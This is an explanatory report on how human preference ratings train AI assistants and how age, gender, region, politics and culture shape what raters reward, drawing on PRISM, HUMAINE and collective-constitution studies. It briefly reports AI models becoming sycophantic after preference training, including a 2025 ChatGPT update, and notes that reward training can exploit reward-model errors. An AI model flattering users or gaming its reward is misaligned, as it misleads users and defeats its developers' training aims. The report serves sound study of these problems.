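# Demographic and cultural differences in what people reward in AI assistants

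## How preference labels are collected and where group differences can show

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that generates text, trained to respond helpfully to requests. As part of that training, developers show people two or more answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked. These people, called raters, live in different countries and differ in age, gender, politics and religion. If their judgements vary with these characteristics, an assistant's manner and its handling of disputed subjects will depend partly on who did the rating.

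Researchers want to know which standards for a good answer differ between groups. They also ask whether groups differ over contested values, meaning moral, political or religious commitments on which a population openly disagrees, or over style (length, lists, warmth, directness), and whose preferences prevail when a developer pools everyone's judgements. All three questions depend on the individual labels and how training uses them.

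### From comparisons to an assistant's behaviour

Preference data are records of which of several answers to a prompt a person preferred, or how highly the person rated each one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of rated conversations released with the paper *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). A rater asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

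Developers collect such comparisons because judging two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. In the standard procedure, which Liu and colleagues set out in three stages, the developer first trains the language model to imitate answers written by people. The comparisons come in at the second stage, where they serve to train a reward model: a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Its usual basis is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

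P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 73 choose A. The formula reproduces that share when r(A) exceeds r(B) by about 1. A gap of 2 corresponds to 88 raters choosing A, and a gap of zero to an even split. Rewards of 1 and 0 yield the same prediction as rewards of 11 and 10, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

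Training uses the formula to infer scores from the recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. This penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored the chosen answer 1 point below. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over all the pairs. The trained model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

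In the third stage, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty also keeps the assistant close to its earlier version, because unrestricted training for reward will produce answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, which is called direct preference optimisation. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a small Llama model on the pooled ratings of all PRISM participants. The model became wordier, more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

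Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT with, among other changes, an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The assistant became sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* attributes the problem to several changes combined, so the clicks are not proven to be the sole cause. But the company also wrote, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy until then.

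Human labels are one influence among several. OpenAI starts from written principles and uses ratings to teach the model how to apply them, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Labels can also come from hired experts, other AI models or automatic checkers, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. According to the same book, the Bradley–Terry formula is a local approximation and doesn't imply that human values really are a single number. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that a reward model has to combine helpfulness, honesty and much else into a single number, and that preferences shift with context and framing.

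For the study of groups, the formula's most important feature is that it has no term for the rater. If two groups of equal size choose A 80% and 20% of the time, hypothetical figures from Wu and Bodhwani's *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), A wins half the pooled comparisons and the fitted gap in reward is zero, as it would be if every rater were indifferent. When the groups are unequal in size, the score favours the larger one, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) denies that pooled comparisons recover a neutral "human preference".

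### What it means to reward a principle

A principle is a plain-language rule that explains or guides choices between answers, such as "choose the more concise answer". A short list of principles is often called a constitution. A stated preference is a principle that people express, in a survey or in their own words, before seeing any answers. People's choices may also fit a principle, whether or not they would put it into words. This is usually called a revealed preference, though Kirk and colleagues write "contextual preference", because economists use "revealed preference" for a set of assumptions that let them infer preferences from choices.

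The claim that a group rewards a principle is of the second kind. With pairwise choices, the measure can be the share of choices that fit the principle. If a group judges 200 pairs in which one answer is clearly shorter and picks the shorter one 120 times, its choices fit "choose the more concise answer" 60% of the time, so it rewards concision in that set of pairs. A group that picked the shorter answer 90 times, or 45% of the time, would be rewarding length.

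With numerical ratings, researchers can estimate how many points a feature is worth. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, model each PRISM rating as the sum of a baseline for the conversation, a weight for each measured feature of the text, and adjustments for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. The baseline absorbs everything that answers to the same prompt share, so the weights come only from comparisons each person made among those answers. The weight on length was 5.56 points on a 100-point scale per standard deviation. A group difference would appear as a difference in these weights, say 8 points per standard deviation for one age group and 3 for another.

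These weights are associations. In the South African example, the winning answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, so that comparison alone does not show which of the three features the rater rewarded. More comparisons help only to the extent that these features vary separately. Someone who asks for brevity may still rate longer answers higher because those answers contained what they wanted. Raters may also reward things they would reject on reflection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rater who rewards confidence in a wrong answer, and describes labels in general as judgements made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure.

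The candidate answers limit what a rater's choice can reveal. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a reward model coarse preferences about format or refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness. The same limit applies to differences in values. If two groups disagree bitterly about abortion but all four candidate answers give the same careful summary of both sides, the ratings can't reflect that disagreement.

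### The levels at which groups can differ

Studies in this field often report that groups "differ", or that they do not, while measuring different things. It helps to separate five levels.

| Level | What researchers compare | What else can produce a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The subjects people raise with an assistant | Task instructions; events in the news that month |
| Stated principles | Survey answers and self-written constitutions | Different habits in using a survey scale |
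| Models | Which models win or score highest | Different prompts; which models each person happened to see |
| Text features | How much length, lists or refusals add to or take from a rating | Features that occur together; different prompts |
| Severity of harm | How unsafe people judge the same conversation to be | A general tendency towards high or low scores |

A group difference at one level need not appear at another. Two groups that want the same things from an answer can still rank models differently because they ask about different topics. In a hypothetical example from Kirk and colleagues, men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly, so men rate GPT-4 lower than women do. Two groups can also rank a model equally while rewarding different things, for example if one likes its long answers and the other likes that it rarely refuses.

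Surveys about principles can hide differences between groups. Nearly everyone agrees that an assistant should be factual, but groups may still disagree about which answer on a disputed subject is factual. Wide disagreement about a principle may also have no effect on ratings if few conversations involve it.

Pairwise choices can hide differences in how severely groups judge harm. Suppose one group scores two answers 80 and 60, while a stricter group scores them 60 and 40. Both groups prefer the first answer, so the 20-point difference disappears when a researcher turns the ratings into pairwise choices. Research on severity therefore needs many people to judge the same material on a scale. In DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, several people whose backgrounds are recorded rate each conversation this way.

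### The PRISM dataset

Most preference datasets record little or nothing about the raters, so they can't be used to look for group differences. PRISM was an attempt to fill this gap, and much of the later work draws on it. *PEARL* (November 2026) described it as the only public dataset that combines persistent rater identities, profiles of what each person wants, numerical ratings and several candidate answers per prompt.

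Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They collected the data from 22 November to 22 December 2023. Participants first completed a survey in which they rated how important various qualities of an AI model's answers were to them, wrote a few sentences of instructions for an ideal assistant, described their own values, and gave their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, command of English and country. The background questions did not cover political affiliation, so PRISM on its own cannot be used to compare left-wing and right-wing participants.

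Of the 1,500, 1,396 went on to talk with AI models, in 8,011 conversations. The instructions asked each person for six, two of each type:

- in an unguided conversation, the participant could raise anything at all;
- in a values conversation, something important to the participant, such as work, religion, family or politics;
- in a controversy conversation, something on which people in the participant's community or country would disagree.

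Kirk and colleagues report 3,113 unguided conversations, 2,460 on values and 2,438 on controversies. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening prompt, and up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answered it. The participant then rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, giving two versions of each further reply for the participant to rate. These later pairs are very similar, so the opening turn is more informative for comparing models. After the conversation, participants scored their top-rated opening answer on a list of qualities, said how much each quality had mattered to their choice, and commented in their own words. The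 dataset contains 68,371 rated answers.

Scores can be converted into pairwise choices, but not the other way around. However, people use sliders differently, and PRISM's scores cluster at 1, 50 and 100. Scores are also noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical answer, from the same model to the same prompt, between 15 and 90 points apart on different occasions. Its search kept only pairs at least 15 points apart, so it shows that these inconsistencies happen but not how often.

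Prolific supplied samples from the United States (386 people) and the United Kingdom (341) matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the American sample still had too many white and middle-aged people. Kirk and colleagues resampled to correct this, which left 230 Americans and 243 Britons, with some categories still off the census by up to about seven percentage points. For other countries, they set quotas to balance world regions and, where they could, the sexes.

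Outside the two large samples, the groups in PRISM are small. Everyone had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English. About 65% of the participants are white and half are non-religious; 31 are Muslim and five are Hindu. Only 60 were born in Asia. Of the 118 from Africa, 91 are South African, and 47 of the 50 from the Middle East are Israeli, so a PRISM finding about either region is mostly about one country. All the participants are crowdworkers, at ease online and paid by the hour, and the researchers concede that some may have favoured a badly behaved model because it was more entertaining.

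Because participants wrote their own prompts, few people judged the same answers. The exceptions, such as a cluster of prompts in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, are too small to support a general comparison. The researchers also told the models to stay within about 50 words so that length would not outweigh other differences between answers. The models often exceeded this limit, and answers averaged 89 words, so length still varied, though within a much narrower range than in ordinary use.

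The models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, are now several generations old. Most had gone through their developers' alignment training, which narrowed the range of behaviour that raters saw. A group that would have rewarded an openly partisan or devout assistant had little chance to show that preference.

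## What different groups say they want from an AI assistant

In PRISM's opening survey, before seeing any answers, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that qualities such as being factual and informative were important.

Kirk and colleagues found that participants nearly agreed on factuality, fluency and helpfulness, with mean scores between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. Opinions about creativity, diversity and personal values varied far more. When the survey asked whether an assistant should reflect the participant's own values, the mean was 54 and the standard deviation 26. These scores were close to a bell curve, so about two thirds of participants gave a score between 28 and 80.

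That question measures how much people want their values reflected, not which values they hold, so a devout participant and an atheist could both answer 90 and want opposite things. The spread is also among individuals, and it could be just as wide if every country averaged 54, so it does not show that groups differ.

### What people wrote in their own words

Sliders cover only the qualities that researchers thought to include, but participants could raise anything in their written instructions for an ideal assistant, such as traits it should always show, behaviour they did not want, or changes to suit settings like professional help and storytelling. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) classified all 1,500 replies, which averaged 40 words, in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*

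One researcher read every reply and labelled 400 of them without a preset list, to learn what came up. The pair then settled on a fixed list of about 50 values, adapted from ValueCompass, a framework that draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They added human-like behaviour and relationship-seeking, which participants raised often, and redefined a few other values. "Social order", for instance, came to mean an AI's guardrails (its refusals, warnings and content rules). For each reply, the researcher marked every value as wanted (1), opposed (−1), mixed or unclear (0), or absent. A language model also coded the full set, and a second person independently coded a tenth of it.

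To see how far the coders agreed, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement was moderate both between the two human coders (kappa 0.49) and between the first coder and the language model on the full set (0.51). Kappa adjusts for chance, so two coders who agree on 90% of replies but would agree on 80% by chance have a kappa of 0.5. The first coder had seen the model's results before she finished her own coding, so her agreement with the second coder is the better check. The order of the values is more reliable than any single count, since the first coder and the model shared nine of their ten most frequent values, although the model found more mentions overall.

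These are the first coder's counts for the most common requests and the most disputed ones:

| Value | Wanted it | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 (49%) | 0 |
| Friendliness and support | 348 (23%) | 6 |
| Usefulness | 334 (22%) | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 (22%) | 4 |
| Protection from danger | 319 (21%) | 0 |
| Clear, understandable answers | 291 (19%) | 1 |
| Prudence (weighing evidence, admitting doubt) | 276 (18%) | 0 |
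| Customisation | 183 (12%) | 17 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 (9%) | 76 |
| Guardrails | 106 (7%) | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 (1%) | 265 |

Nearly half the participants asked for truthfulness, while fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Most of them used only words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who elaborated meant different things. Some wanted the AI to present every side and leave the conclusion to the user. Others wanted expert consensus or reputable sources, and a smaller number pointed to procedures such as peer review. A few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and told the AI to ignore political correctness when it got in the way. An assistant that defers to expert consensus would please those who wanted expert sources but might well frustrate those who wanted unpopular knowledge.

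People also disagree about what a neutral assistant would be. Of the 282 people who mentioned influence over users' opinions, 265 opposed it. Many wanted to make their own decisions. Others worried about bias, but of opposite kinds. One participant objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint", and another to a "woke/liberal" one.

### Where people openly disagree

Some disagreements were in plain view. To find them, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale gave each value a controversy score, which divides the smaller of the two camps by everyone who mentioned the value:

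controversy = min(number in favour, number against) / total mentions

The score is 0.5 when equal numbers of people want and oppose something and nobody is undecided, and near 0 when almost everyone is on one side. Human-like behaviour scores 76/229, or 0.33, and guardrails 38/162, or 0.23. Influencing opinions scores only 0.04, because almost everyone rejected it. The formula ignores how many people mentioned a value, so the scores are informative only for values with a reasonable number of mentions. Spiritual life, for example, scores the maximum of 0.5, but only two people mentioned it, one for and one against.

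The dispute over human-like behaviour is largely about style. People who favoured it wanted warmth, humour, natural conversation and sometimes emotional support, and a few asked for simulated empathy even though they knew it wasn't real. Opponents wanted the AI to be distant. One called human-like AI "very creepy", and some feared it would replace human relationships.

People disagree about guardrails because their values differ. Supporters wanted protection from harmful content, while opponents spoke of "censorship" and of answers that were "watered down". Those in between included people whose own fiction a model had wrongly flagged and people who would accept restrictions if the user could override them after a warning. Changing the assistant's tone would not settle the disagreement, because supporters and opponents differ on how much risk of harm is acceptable in exchange for unfiltered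 information.

### Gender, education and region

To see whether these individual disagreements reflected group differences, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran a regression for each common value. The outcome was 1 if a participant asked for the value and 0 otherwise, and the predictors were age, gender, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, region and experience with AI. A coefficient of −0.125 for men means that men were 12.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the value than other participants whose other recorded characteristics were the same.

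| Group | More likely to ask for | Less likely to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Men | | Friendliness and support (−0.125), politeness (−0.056), creativity (−0.041) |
| People with a graduate or professional degree | Prudence (+0.119), truthfulness (+0.107), diverse viewpoints (+0.068) | Politeness (−0.112), friendliness and support (−0.088) |
| Latin America | | Truthfulness (−0.133) |
| Germanic Europe | Prudence (+0.214) | |
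| Nordic countries | Customisation (+0.192) | |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Customisation (+0.087) | |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | | Diverse viewpoints (−0.080) |

Some of these figures are unsettled even within the paper. In the appendix, the coefficient for politeness among people with graduate degrees is −0.09. The one for diverse viewpoints in sub-Saharan Africa is −0.07, with a p-value of 0.051 where the main text has 0.020. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.)

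Gender differences appear mainly in how friendly and polite people want the assistant to be, with guardrails a possible exception. Among participants who mentioned guardrails, men were 26 points less likely to support them when the researchers counted mixed opinions as opposition. When the researchers left out mixed opinions, the gap was 21 points and just missed statistical significance.

Among people who clearly wanted or clearly rejected human-like behaviour, those from Germanic Europe were 43 percentage points less likely to want it. The size of this gap is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 80 points. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that a German scepticism about machines may explain the region's requests for prudence, but say they are unsure how to interpret the other regional results.

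The whole table is best treated as a source of hypotheses, which is how the researchers present it, mainly because people may want things they leave out of a 40-word reply. Participants gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average scores in the high eighties when asked about them directly, but only half mentioned truth when answering an open question. Latin Americans could value truth as much as everyone else and still mention it less, perhaps because they took it for granted or because AI errors had been less prominent in the news they read.

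Short replies also force people to choose which values to mention. The average participant asked for fewer than three of the 50 or so, and someone who wrote about evidence had less room to write about manners. People with graduate degrees asked for truthfulness and prudence more often and for friendliness and politeness less often. All four results could come from a single difference in what came to mind first. Command of English may matter too. With region held constant, native speakers were 10 points more likely than others to say that an AI should not push opinions, but it is unclear whether they cared more about this or found it easier to put into words.

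The appendix lists more than 500 coefficients across 16 regressions, so about 25 of them would have p-values below 0.05 even if background had no effect at all. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also used the same replies to decide which categories to keep separate and to estimate the gaps, which makes the p-values smaller than they should be.

The gender gap in friendliness is the best supported of these results. It is five times its standard error, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, even in 500 comparisons. The Latin American gap in truthfulness is 2.6 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce about four or five gaps that large in 500 comparisons. However, the two human coders understood the friendliness category differently, so another coder might find a larger or smaller gender gap.

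### Voting on rules for a chatbot

A public vote avoids omissions because participants respond to stated rules instead of having to think of them. In 2023, Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography. The organisers could not balance it by race, and they admitted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, confused participants in pilots without that screening had submitted off-topic statements.

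Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the organisers removed duplicate, nonsensical, irrelevant and abusive ones. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the results as largely consensual. Its index of division is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when votes split evenly. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a vote of about 87 to 13 if nobody passes.

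The software also sorted participants into two opinion groups by placing people with similar votes near each other on a two-dimensional map and looking for clusters. In the raw data, one group had 708 members and the other 386. Neither group corresponds to an age band, gender or party. Huang and colleagues chose not to break the votes down by demographic characteristics, citing privacy and the risk of appearing to speak for particular groups.

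The groups split on whether an AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and on whether it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. Huang and colleagues, who organised the vote, had included both statements among the 21 examples they wrote to start it, and had marked both in advance as potentially controversial. The degree of consensus therefore depended partly on which statements people voted on. People readily agree that an AI should be honest or should not bully anyone, but they disagree when they have to give up one value for another.

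Other statements failed because few people in either group liked them, which is evidence of agreement in the sample. These statements included proposals that AI should have emotion, that it should not give advice, and that developers should not train it on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

To select rules for a constitution, Huang and colleagues multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group accept a statement, about 83% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, well below the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement that 86% of each group accepts scores 0.74 and is included. The method thus gives the smaller group nearly a veto, whereas pooled preference data favour the larger group. It also ensures that the constitution contains little that divided the groups.

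The result was a list of 75 principles. About half its ideas overlapped with the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written, and it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small model, now obsolete, on each list. The model trained on the public's list more often declined to give opinions on political survey questions, and Huang and colleagues think the principles about impartiality were probably the reason. Its answers matched those of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, two to three percentage points less well than the other model's did. Voters had agreed that an AI should be balanced, but they had not voted on whether balance means declining to answer.

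### From rules to example answers

OpenAI tried to narrow that gap between rule and behaviour by showing people specific answers. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third were in the United States, and the rest were in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. All could read English, and they could explain their choices in their native language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different behaviour, and ranked four candidate answers to each. OpenAI generated three of the four answers to cover a realistic range of opinions about the best reply, which PRISM's designers had not tried to do.

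OpenAI then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. It had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high for the principles on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower for political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

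Those gaps are between participants and the company's rules. Countries or age groups may also differ from each other on these subjects, but OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them to future research. Some of the 80% agreement may come from GPT-5 Thinking's training on data about human preferences and not from the wording of the Spec.

### Control and connection

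Neither exercise asked what sort of relationship people want with an AI. Psychologists have a theory about how culture might affect this, which distinguishes two models of the self. In the independent model, people see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings. In the interdependent model, they see themselves as connected to other people and their environment, and they adjust to both. Earlier research associates the independent model with European Americans and the interdependent model with Chinese people, and finds elements of both among African Americans.

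Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, used the theory to predict what each of the three groups would want. They expected people who see their surroundings as something to act on to want control over AI, and people who see themselves as part of their surroundings to be more comfortable with AI that acts on them. A pilot survey first confirmed that Chinese respondents were more likely than either American group to see the ideal environment as one that influences human behaviour.

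In the main survey, respondents imagined an ideal AI of the future. European Americans placed more importance on controlling it. They preferred an AI that had little autonomy or spontaneity, had no emotion, and provided care without needing any. Chinese respondents placed more importance on connecting with AI and were more willing to let it influence them. African Americans' answers shared features with those of both other groups.

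This is better evidence of a group difference than a regional coefficient from the PRISM replies, because Ge and colleagues asked every group the same questions and tested a prediction. They still call their findings preliminary and warn that people within each group vary a great deal. Their questions covered AI of all kinds, including systems built into homes and other surroundings. Someone who wants a connection with such a system may or may not want a chatbot to sound affectionate when it explains a tax form.

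Too few PRISM participants were born in Asia to settle the question. The small Asian group in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's regressions was 23 points less likely than others to ask for friendliness, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 44 points. One would expect people who want to connect with AI to ask for friendliness more often. People in different countries may also use the same word for different wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research by Hohendanner and colleagues in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all wanted AI in education to be accessible. The Nigerians meant that its output should be good, while the Germans and Japanese meant that it should adapt to the individual student.

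## Ratings of live conversations by people of known background

People judging live conversations must choose between real answers, whereas people answering a survey can ask for an assistant that is both thorough and brief. Two large studies, PRISM and HUMAINE, let people of known background chat about whatever they liked and then judge the models. Groups ranked the models differently in both studies, but because people chose their own subjects, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to taste.

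### What people asked about

Kirk and colleagues first checked whether different people bring different subjects to an AI. They used software to turn each opening prompt in PRISM into a list of 768 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists. They then compressed each list to 20 numbers and used an algorithm to find dense groups of at least 80 prompts. About 70% of the prompts fell into 22 clusters, with topics ranging from job hunting and recipes to abortion and the death penalty. The rest were too scattered to fit any cluster.

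For each cluster, Kirk and colleagues then estimated how much each personal characteristic changed the probability of raising that subject. The regression included gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity, religion and type of conversation. Of the 638 coefficients for personal characteristics, 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level, compared with about six expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. People aged 55 and over asked more about elections and travel, and less about relationships and jobs, than those aged 18 to 24. Black participants brought up climate change less often than white participants, and people from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

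These tendencies are weak. The regressions explain on average 3%, and at most 11%, of the variation in whether someone raised a given subject. Some characteristics also overlap too much to separate. PRISM's Middle Eastern participants were almost all Israeli, and 57% were Jewish, so their frequent questions about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict could reflect nationality, ethnicity or religion. The date also mattered, because collection began about six weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict alone accounts for 4% of all prompts.

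### Which models moved up or down

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using ratings from the 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of the three types of conversation. They converted the ratings of opening answers into contests between pairs of models and treated scores within five points of each other as a tie.

The ranking method is based on a random walk between models, which can start at any model. Each step selects a challenger at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of contests that the challenger won against the current model. Otherwise, the walk stays at the current model. A model's score is the share of time that the walk spends on it in the long run. Wins over strong opponents count for more than wins over weak ones because the walk spends more time on strong models, which gives it more chances to move from them to the models that beat them.

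The models' rankings varied between groups of participants. Compared with their overall rank, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa, a small Llama model seven places lower among those from Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 four places lower among Americans. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

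These examples are among the largest shifts that Kirk and colleagues found, and some of them may be chance. When they repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the top ten models varied so much that almost any of the ten could rank first. In a sample of that size, any two models are compared only about 14 times, versus 168 in the full set. PRISM's Asian and African groups are about that size, so both of the seven-place shifts could be chance. The American shift is smaller but more credible, because it reflects the ratings of a few hundred people.

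The differences were larger between PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors chat with two anonymous models and vote for one. Among the 14 models in both datasets, OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did much better. Arena visitors often want help with code and other tasks, whereas PRISM's instructions steered people towards values and controversies. The two groups of people also differ, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the people from the effect of their questions.

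### HUMAINE: age, politics and ethnicity

HUMAINE is a much larger study, designed to compare groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports 119,890 judgements of 28 models by 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. All three authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells recruitment to AI developers, so the company benefits if developers conclude that they need representative samples. The paper passed peer review at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and Prolific has published the judgements.

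Participants saw two unnamed models side by side and chose their own subject. Each message went to both models at once, and the conversation had to last at least three turns (the median was six). Another AI model watched for lazy or repetitive messages and warned the people who sent them. Participants then chose model A, model B or a tie on five questions:

- core task performance and reasoning;
- communication style and presentation;
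- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness, meaning how smoothly the model followed the conversation;
- trust, ethics and safety;
- the overall winner.

The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities. Many of those ratings were correlated, so Petrova and colleagues merged them into four groups.

Every participant belongs to several groups at once. If a 25-year-old Black Labour supporter prefers one model, the choice might have to do with age, ethnicity, politics or none of these. To separate them, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry formula. Each AI model has a general skill, plus an adjustment for each age band, ethnic group and political affiliation. For a given rater, the advantage of model A over model B is

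η = skill(A) − skill(B) + (1/√3) × [adjustments(A) − adjustments(B)]

where the adjustments are the sum of the three that apply to that rater. The factor 1/√3 keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. The probabilities of the three possible judgements are then

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z, with Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

The parameter ν sets how readily people call a tie, and each of the five questions has its own value. If models A and B are evenly matched and ν = 0.22, 10% of judgements are ties and each model wins 45%. If a rater's adjustments favour A by 0.2 in total, η is 0.2/√3, or about 0.12, and A wins 50% of judgements.

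A hypothetical sample shows how the formula assigns a preference to one characteristic. Suppose that 70% of the Democrats are young but only 30% of the Republicans are. In both parties, young people choose one model over another 60% of the time, and older people choose it 50% of the time. Democrats as a whole then choose it 57% of the time and Republicans 53%, because more of the Democrats are young. An adjustment for age fits all four combinations of age and party, whereas an adjustment for party would wrongly predict that older Democrats favour the model more than older Republicans do. The fitting procedure therefore assigns the preference to age. No calculation could separate the two characteristics if every Democrat in the sample were young and every Republican old.

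The fitting procedure also pulls each adjustment towards zero unless the data support a larger one, which protects against reading too much into results from a small group. Petrova and colleagues then weighted the groups to match the census.

| Characteristic | Groups | Average shift from overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over | 2.8 places |
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, Independent; Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK | 1.5 places |
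| Ethnicity | US: White, African American, Hispanic, Asian; UK: White, Black, Asian, Other | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people and came first among them in both countries.

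Chance contributes to the average shifts for age, politics and ethnicity, because many of the lower-ranked models are so close that a few votes can reorder them. The larger shift for age than for the other two is therefore more informative than the figure of 2.8. PRISM's shifts of seven places are not comparable with these averages because they are extremes.

The age adjustment also includes the effects of anything that correlates with age and is missing from the formula. Petrova and colleagues did not adjust for gender, education or income. If older participants had used AI less, and inexperience drove their choices, the age adjustment would include that effect.

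The formula also assumes that characteristics add up, so that being over 55 shifts the preferences of Labour and Conservative supporters equally. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on how often people called ties. Among Americans, age and politics added up almost perfectly, and particular combinations of the two accounted for only 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups. The figure was 35% for the same combinations in the United Kingdom, and 50% for British combinations of politics and ethnicity. But some of those British groups are tiny (there are 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK), which exaggerates the effect of combinations. The test also covered only ties, so it doesn't show whether the assumption holds for which model people prefer.

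Rankings also differ between the two countries. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models and data up to June 2026, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the United States, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in the United Kingdom. Prolific attributes this to different tastes in substance and style. It adds that a slight average difference between people in the two countries is enough to cause such shifts, because neighbouring models in the middle of the ranking win almost equally often.

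### What a tie on trust means

Participants called a tie on the overall winner 10% of the time, and on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time. A tie means only that one person saw no difference between two models, so the second figure does not show that people agree about ethics. For example, a devout Christian and a committed atheist who each ask about football will probably both call a tie on ethics without revealing anything about their values.

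Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may have become equally safe, or open conversation may be a poor way to judge safety. They favour the second, and the subjects people chose support it. When an AI model classified the conversations, 71.5% were requests for information and 10.5% were requests for personal advice. Sport, technology, cooking and the creative arts were four of the five most common subjects, and a chat about any of them can easily end without raising an ethical question.

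Prolific's later report describes "trust flips", in which a person picks one model overall but judges the other better on trust. These are concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion, so people tell models apart on trust when the subject matters enough. This is some evidence against the idea that models have become equal.

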